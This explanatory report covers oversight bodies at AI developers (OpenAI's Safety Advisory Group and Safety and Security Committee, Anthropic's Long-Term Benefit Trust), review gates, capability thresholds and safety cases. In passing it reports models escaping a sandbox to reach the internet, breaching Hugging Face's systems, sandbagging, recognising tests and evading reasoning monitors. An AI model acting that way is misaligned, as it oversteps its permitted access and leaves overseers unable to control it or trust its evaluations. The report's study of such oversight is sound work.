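# Internal oversight bodies at AI developers and the cost of deciding together

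## What an oversight body does, and why deciding together is costly

An oversight body at an AI developer is a group, inside the company or attached to it, whose task is to check the decisions of the people who build and sell its models. It may be a panel of senior staff, a committee of the board, a trust that holds rights over the company, or a team of visiting researchers. Most of its work concerns frontier models, the most capable systems anyone can build at a given time. Each added body may catch a mistake before a model does harm, but it also takes time, gives people one more thing to bargain over, and may leave a question undecided.

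OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in September 2026. Its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that gain against the chance of unauthorised behaviour. Its researchers raised security concerns, and OpenAI delayed the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

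Such a delay can leave a developer behind its competitors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The people who built a model have spent months on it and generally want customers to have it, and those judging it know that a competitor may release something similar while they deliberate.

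### From training to release

A developer makes a frontier model in stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score. Employees then start using the model for their own work, often before customers can. Finally, the company offers the model to the public through an app or a programming interface, or publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, similarly divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

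Decisions about a model cannot all wait until just before release, when outsiders first meet it, because a model in training can already act. Developers give models tools and let them work in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them away from other systems. On 20 September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe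 enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as a goal it has yet to reach.

Internal use needs its own decision because it expands the model's access. IT之家 notes that employees may connect the model to the open internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. They may also use it to build its successor, so an unnoticed flaw could affect the next model too.

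Releasing a model gives strangers access to it, and some of them will try to misuse it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful use, fell short of the standard it wanted. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot recall them the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

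A review gate is a point that a model may not pass without approval from a named person or body. Developers usually describe their gates in a safety framework, a published document stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides. Most of the detail concerns capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

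OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it can meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. It counts as "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and for cybersecurity, some of those safeguards must be in place before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified what those are, it must halt further development.

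In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

Thresholds settle some arguments early, but people still have to judge whether a model has crossed one and whether the safeguards are good enough. They also have to choose how much harm a framework should cover. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single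 incident.

### Position and power

Oversight bodies differ in their relationship to the company's management. A management review group consists of the company's senior staff. A board committee consists of directors, who oversee management and can usually replace the chief executive. A trust or foundation is separate from management and holds legal rights over the company. An advisory council is a group of outside experts whom the company consults. An outside assessor is an organisation that tests models or examines the developer's methods. Sometimes it works as an embedded assessor, with access to internal systems for a set period. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four organisations would work as embedded assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

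Internal reviewers can learn a good deal about a model because they work near the training team, but their careers depend on the people they review. Outside reviewers have less to lose by objecting, but they usually know less about the model.

Oversight bodies also differ in how much power they have. An advisory body gives an opinion that others may ignore. If a release requires a body's approval, the model waits until the body says yes. If the body has only a veto, the release goes ahead unless the body says no. This difference matters most when reviewers are too busy or divided to reach a decision, because the model is then released only if their approval wasn't required. Some bodies have no say over any single model and instead appoint or remove the people who decide. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes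 part of the board. When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

The following description is based on the two companies' documents and the terms of the assessor Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Who | Position | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Management review group | Recommends |
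| Chief executive or a designated person, OpenAI | Management | Makes the final decision |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Board committee | Reviews decisions and can require reports; the board may reverse a decision |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Outside trust | None directly; elects and removes directors |
| Independent experts whom OpenAI consults | Outside advisers | Give opinions when asked |
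| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Outside assessor | Examines evidence and publishes findings |

Whether people work inside or outside a developer is a poor guide to their power over a release. A developer might consult a council of eminent, entirely independent scientists about biological risk. If the council had the role that OpenAI gives its external experts, it would supply input to an internal group, and the company would remain free to release the model. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the go or no-go decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That one employee could stop a launch that every adviser supports, or approve one that they oppose.

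The power to publish findings is stronger than the power to advise but weaker than a veto. thezvi quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. A damaging report could make a release embarrassing, but how much that restrains a company depends on whether customers, investors and governments react.

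### What a joint decision costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed decision costs in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Decision cost is the time, effort and bargaining a group needs to reach a decision, including the cost of delay. Each member has to make up their own mind, and then the members have to reconcile their answers. Buchanan and Tullock attribute the extra cost of collective choice to this second step. People who want different things have a reason to hide what they would settle for. For example, a product manager who could accept two more weeks of testing may offer one, and a safety lead who needs two may ask for four.

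Buchanan and Tullock concede that if decision cost were all that mattered, it would be best for one person to decide for everyone. The case for sharing the decision rests on external cost, the harm a person expects from decisions that others can make without that person's consent. Anthropic used much the same idea to justify its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge for the risks the company imposes on it.

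So an extra reviewer does not automatically protect the public. A colleague with the same bonus and deadline adds to the decision cost and may not object to anything the public would object to. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue that if the common good were easy to identify and everyone pursued it, government would have little reason for cumbersome procedures, and one official could decide. Their argument therefore depends on conflicting interests and leaves out another purpose of safety review, which is to catch errors. Two engineers who want the same outcome can still interpret a test result differently, and one may catch the other's mistake.

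Groups can reduce decision costs without handing everything to one person. *The Costs of Decision-Making* observes that individuals adopt rules for their daily choices and think again only when they want to depart from them. A capability threshold does something similar for a company. Staff argue once about where to set it, and afterwards mostly about whether a given model has crossed it.

How much oversight is worthwhile may also change as a company grows. Anthropic designed its trust's powers to increase over time. It hypothesized that a young company often works best with simple governance and few stakeholders, and that checks become more important as the company's effects on society grow. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment.

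People who complain that oversight is slow may mean that it takes many hours of work or that it takes many days to get an answer. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which takes their hours away from building products. Anthropic also plans a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait itself takes almost no labour, whereas a meeting of forty people on one afternoon takes a good deal of labour but delays nothing by more than a day.

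Deadlock is worse than either, since the group reaches no decision and more time may not help. It blocks a release that needs the group's approval, but allows one that can go ahead unless the group objects. A company can prevent deadlock by letting someone decide alone. OpenAI did this for its Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster" because management may decide without it. However, this also lets management decide without the group when the group is right.

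### Wrongful release and wrongful hold

A review can go wrong by letting an unsafe model through (a wrongful release) or by stopping a safe one (a wrongful hold). Both errors can happen at any gate. For example, a reviewer who allows a dangerous training run to continue commits a wrongful release even if no customer sees the model.

With the same evidence, a reviewer can usually reduce wrongful releases only by needlessly restricting or delaying more models, and vice versa. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. This policy guards against wrongful release, but it also means that some harmless models will carry safeguards they do not need, or be delayed until those safeguards are ready. Leaning toward caution is sound because tests before release tend to understate what a model can do,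 as people later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI accordingly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on those abilities.

A wrongful release can injure members of the public who had no part in the decision. The people deciding feel the effects of a wrongful hold sooner, because the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead. The public loses out from a wrongful hold too, since the abilities that worry reviewers can also help scientists find cures and engineers protect computer systems.

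Holding back a model prevents less harm if a less careful developer releases an equally capable one in the meantime. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards in that situation if it confirms the rival's release, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

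The two errors also differ in how easy they are to discover. Victims, users or journalists may reveal harm from a released model. A wrongful hold leaves little evidence, because nobody outside the company has used the model. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra whether OpenAI prevented an accident or held back a model that would have behaved well.

Reviewers have options between release and refusal. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend different conditions for a deployment or ask for more evidence about the safeguards. Johnson reported that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Restricted use exposes fewer people to a bad model, gives the company some of the benefit of a good one, and produces evidence that a complete hold would not.

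## How a safety review becomes a decision inside the company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on a release, management decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. OpenAI set out these steps in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach when it published a second framework for regulators in May 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the 2025 framework by August 2026 because much of it dated from 2023 and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

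### Which dangers and models the group reviews

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. To be tracked, an ability must be measurable and plausibly able to lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's safety framework.

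Some dangers fail these tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that many of its risks need solutions across a whole system or society, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A SAG member who thought a new model dangerously persuasive would therefore have no capability threshold to cite. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its work there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

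The review covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees will use them. An old model needs a new review if OpenAI changes how people can use it in a way that makes the earlier reports out of date, such as by releasing its weights. A smaller model made from one that OpenAI has already judged below the High threshold normally needs no extra safeguards unless staff suspect a significant gain in ability.

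If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. The SAG also approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how an ability could lead to severe harm. On most other matters it can only recommend.

### From test scores to a capability level

Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, the testers use its most powerful settings and a version that almost never refuses a request. If OpenAI intends to release the weights, the testers should also try training the model further, since an attacker could do the same.

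The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can recommend a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. It takes more time and money than an automated test, so OpenAI uses it where the SAG needs more evidence.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score on them does not establish it. For example, a model that cannot break into a poorly defended practice network is unlikely to break into a well-defended one. If it does break into the practice network, the reviewers still have to find out whether it could defeat stronger defenses.

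Other developers leave less to judgement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, identifies capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and notes that xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most. A benchmark makes it harder for management to explain away a bad result, but also for an adviser to object when a model scores well on a poor test. A company that sets a numerical threshold still has to decide who may approve an exception.

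Both approaches depend on the model behaving normally during tests. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should find a way around sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. This has become harder. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and the accuracy of a cautious upper limit depends on how well staff guess what the model is holding back.

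Accounts also differ on who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

### From safeguards to a recommendation

If a model has crossed a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) needs to know whether OpenAI can release it safely. Staff list the ways the release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a level it must reach. They consider malicious users separately from misaligned models, which might cause harm without anyone asking them to.

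Suppose a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's staff might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it. To support this, they could report how often people hired to get past the refusals succeeded and how much effort they needed. Staff might also claim that monitors would catch anyone who got through before the harm became unacceptable, and report how quickly human reviewers respond to an alert. OpenAI could instead offer the model only to people it has reason to trust, but it would then have to show that its identity checks work.

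OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now calls flawed. One weakness is that a model can get a low score by refusing every test question, even though a patient attacker might still get the answers from it. Measuring each safeguard separately gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a better idea of where the protection might fail.

The staff's Safeguards Report also estimates the remaining risk and describes important limitations in the evidence. OpenAI noted that its use of this report and the Capabilities Report parallels Anthropic's equivalent framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then weighs both reports together with the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release or request further tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or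 a more limited release.

OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This spares product teams needless delay, but it also means the SAG has already partly accounted for disruption when its advice reaches management. Management may then count the disruption from a delay a second time.

### When the advisers say no

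If the SAG finds the safeguards on a new model too weak and recommends another month of work, the chief executive may disagree. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive may accept the remaining risk and release the model now. The SAG is therefore not a veto player (a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change).

OpenAI has committed not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A chief executive who overruled the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to deploy one would have to maintain that the safeguards meet this standard, against the advice of the group responsible for assessing them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Overruling the SAG should therefore leave a written record that the board could later use.

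The board can still reverse the decision or order a different course, but release does not require the SSC's approval. A disputed release therefore goes ahead unless the directors learn of the dispute and act. If they act after the launch, they can withdraw a hosted model, but people may already have used it to do harm.

OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may summarise or redact these. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, so an outsider could read a detailed justification for a release without learning that the company's own advisers had opposed it.

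An employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate. But overruling the Safety Advisory Group does not in itself violate the framework, so a complaint would need evidence of something else, such as a missing report or a safeguard that staff knew did not work.

Management also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and management may reappoint them. This brings in new perspectives while keeping some experience in the group, but management could also drop a member who objects often by not reappointing them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a chair could recommend release even if most members disagreed. This avoids deadlock but makes the group's advice depend heavily on one person whom management selected.

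In an emergency, such as the discovery that a model is less safe than staff had thought, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report. The chair should also coordinate an immediate response with management. Speed is useful because the model may already be in use, and waiting for the usual review would leave people at risk.

If the SAG approves a release and management refuses, the model is not released. The SAG cannot force management to end a wrongful hold, and it can prevent a wrongful release only by persuading management or the board.

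Management could also change a rule it finds inconvenient. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but its recommendations go through the same process as its advice on releases, so management can overrule them too. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal department oversees changes and presents important ones to the SSC. The company then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so outsiders might learn of a weaker rule after the company has begun to use it.

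The table applies OpenAI's two frameworks to four kinds of decision.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's capability level | Testing staff supply the evidence | SAG | Management, which makes all final decisions; the board | Evaluations in each tracked area, for major releases |
| Release of a covered model | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | The board | Reasons for the release, possibly with redactions |
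| Change to the Preparedness Framework | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | The board | The revised framework |
| Change to the Frontier Governance Framework | The SAG or any of several senior officials may propose it | The legal department determines which updates are necessary | The SSC and the Irish subsidiary's board oversee important changes | Changes and reasons, within 30 days |

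### Approval for use inside the company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for long periods. By July 2026 the company had given some employees limited access to the model, and they found failures that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also improved the model's training for long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control over what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

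OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, and that it needs to be able to suspend access when something goes wrong. The episode supports limited internal use as a way to find problems before release. It also shows why that use needs its own approval, since employees discovered the failures by giving the model real work.

The 2025 framework covers internal use unevenly. A model with High ability in AI self-improvement needs only strong security controls, unlike one with High ability in cybersecurity. But OpenAI defines High self-improvement ability as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so such a model could have its main effects inside the company. The framework does propose a report on misalignment safeguards if the model can also carry out long tasks without human direction.

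GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at this level. thezvi notes that the company increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. He credits OpenAI for acknowledging the level but doubts that the extra measures would be enough in the most serious cases.

According to its November 2026 account, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The SAG may review these determinations, and the SSC oversees the process. During research, the main protection is keeping models in sandboxes. Once employees start using a model, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on close monitoring of its behaviour. When customers get access, the company also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

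Once a model has access to the company's code and systems, the sandbox offers less protection, and the company needs other ways to stop the model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a "control room" that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though someone still has to notice the problem and give the order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch.

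OpenAI's new, closer monitoring also uses computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead at about 20%. Unlike a SAG meeting, this overhead continues for as long as the model is running.

Stix and colleagues proposed an oversight board for internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). The case for such a board is that internal deployment involves a sharper conflict of interest than public release. The researchers who want to use a new model are often the people who understand it best, and they benefit at once if it speeds up their work. Customers cannot complain about a model they have never seen, and journalists are unlikely to hear about it. A separate board could review internal use before it became routine. But if management could ignore the board's advice, the board would be in the same position as the SAG.

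### How safety cases entered the process

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already used something like a safety case. In a Safeguards Report, the company makes a claim, for example that users cannot get dangerous help, and gives evidence for it. But OpenAI designed these reports mainly for deployment, and its models then began causing trouble earlier, during training or testing.

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that let them execute code. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August, after putting new safety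 and security requirements in place.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Such a rule gives researchers a reason to improve the safeguards quickly, whereas with a fixed waiting period they could do nothing and still resume on schedule. The rule's weakness is that impatient managers may decide a lower standard is good enough.

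OpenAI's framework had left this standard open for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before a model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

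During August, therefore, OpenAI was setting requirements while the training that had to meet them was waiting. One of the main advantages of a threshold is that a company can agree on the necessary safeguards before anyone knows which product they will delay. Setting them while a model is waiting undermines this, because everyone in the discussion knows how much a stricter requirement would delay it. OpenAI did tighten its rules, and it says that doing so was expensive, but rules set this way give less assurance than a standard written a year earlier would have.

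In September, OpenAI called for safety documentation during training and published initial guidelines for safety cases. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI was still developing a framework to turn these practices into rules.

The company doubts that it can yet make its safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. An aircraft engineer can often point to years of experience with similar parts, but a developer training its most capable model yet has to argue from weaker models, and the new model may be dangerous precisely because of how it differs from them.

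By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, according to IT之家. OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases but increase its confidence in them. It has also invited embedded assessors. In a statement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases.

A safety case gives an adviser specific claims to check. If staff claim that a monitor catches nearly all attempts to escape, a reviewer can ask how they tested it and reject that part of the argument if the testing was inadequate. A vague worry is easier to overrule than an objection that identifies a specific gap in the evidence. But even a well-argued safety case does not change who makes the final decision. If the chief executive can accept a safety case that the SAG considers inadequate, the requirement for an adequate one binds the company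 only as long as the chief executive chooses to respect it.

### Legal responsibility inside the company

The *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how OpenAI manages catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. One section covers who is responsible for managing risk.

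That section mostly assigns responsibility to companies within the OpenAI group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the code. Its directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on a release.

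If the SAG opposed a release and the chief executive approved it, the Irish directors would have a reason to look into the European launch. The framework describes no procedure for them to stop the launch, although they may have other powers as directors of the company that provides the model. A regulator would know which company to hold responsible, but would find it harder to tell who had weighed the SAG's objection and decided it was wrong.

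A company may also assign responsibility clearly on paper and still have poor practices. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counted the Hugging Face breach among 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

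OpenAI's European commitments also require it to revisit some decisions after release. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a risk no longer holds, it must reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate. A serious incident or further training that makes the model more capable could trigger this. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether the report needs updating. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

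## Boards, trusts and foundations above management

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group because its members work for him. A board, trust or foundation can overrule a chief executive only if it holds power that the executive did not grant and cannot take back. That power can come from company law, shares that elect directors, or an agreement with a regulator.

### Where power over management comes from

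In an American company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them or sue them for neglecting their duties. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it stressed that only stockholders have these rights. For example, a member of the public who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot vote against the directors who approved it.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director who votes to delay a profitable model can cite that purpose if investors complain. But directors still answer only to stockholders,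 even if they vote to release a dangerous model, so Anthropic thought the legal form insufficient and added the trust.

A company can narrow this gap by creating a special class of shares. These shares may let their holder elect certain directors but give no claim on profits, so the holder has no money at stake.

OpenAI has also made commitments to state attorneys general, who supervise charities such as the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. According to the foundation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year on reviews before OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025, and the company made the commitments in connection with those reviews. Stockholders cannot vote these commitments away, but an attorney general with other priorities might not enforce them.

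### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The other members were five of the company's technical leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose safety decisions they would review. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

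The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Its membership helped with that, since the people who ran the processes probably knew where they were weak. It was much less suited to checking Altman, who would have been helping to advise the board about his own decisions.

The review led OpenAI to change the committee. In September 2024, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired army general. Altman and the technical leaders no longer had seats.

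The company's leaders brief the new committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it receives reports on how models behave afterwards. OpenAI gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The wording left unclear whether four committee members could delay a release that the other directors wanted. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve an integrated safety framework with defined criteria for launches. Seven months later, however, the Preparedness Framework put management in charge of changes to it.

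OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general allows the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. The SSC therefore has a veto, but OpenAI does not need its approval to release a model. The memorandum also requires the company's directors to disregard stockholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions.

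The committee's remit covers the whole of OpenAI, but it belongs to the Foundation's board. Taylor chairs both that board and the board of OpenAI Group. This makes it easier for the charity to find out what the company is planning, but it also means that the same person leads the company's board and the board meant to control the company. The two 2024 announcements about the committee and the Foundation's later account of how it controls the company do not mention OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council or give such a council any power over a release.

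In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also works for the American government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models.

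According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself in his government job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals keep him from using public office to help or harm a company he oversees, but the government loses his help with evaluating models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. The announcement lists no recusals that would limit his work on the committee.

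In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

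Such statements make it harder to dismiss the committee as a group chosen for agreeing with management. If Christiano resigned in protest, many people would want to know why. But he is one member of a committee, and he cannot stop a release unless enough of his colleagues share his concerns.

### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gets its power over Anthropic's board from the company's Class T stock, which only the trust holds. Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees, and the company's board chose the first five, including Paul Christiano, after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

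This method of selection keeps investors from replacing trustees who dislike a profitable plan. But trustees may tend to choose people who think as they do, and a majority could quietly decline to re-elect a colleague who objects too often. As of October 2026 the trust's chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader and one of the first trustees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trust added Stubbs that month. Kahn expected the company's stock market listing to put more pressure on its governance.

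Outsiders do not know all the rules that bind the trustees. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Directors appointed by the trust reached a majority in 2026. loops describes a seven-seat board on which the trust filled four seats. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and preferred stockholders, who had invested on special terms, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors lost their majority in May, when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned, leaving them with three of the six filled seats. By 7 October the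 trust had not replaced him.

With that seat empty, the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats. The company's charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The trust had therefore let its majority lapse, and Dario Amodei could usually break a tie. Finding a director for a company about to go public may take several months, but the delay weakened only the trust, which had the sole power to fill the seat.

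### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and some existing holders sold $81.3 billion of stock, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

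| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F, a single share | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders formed | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
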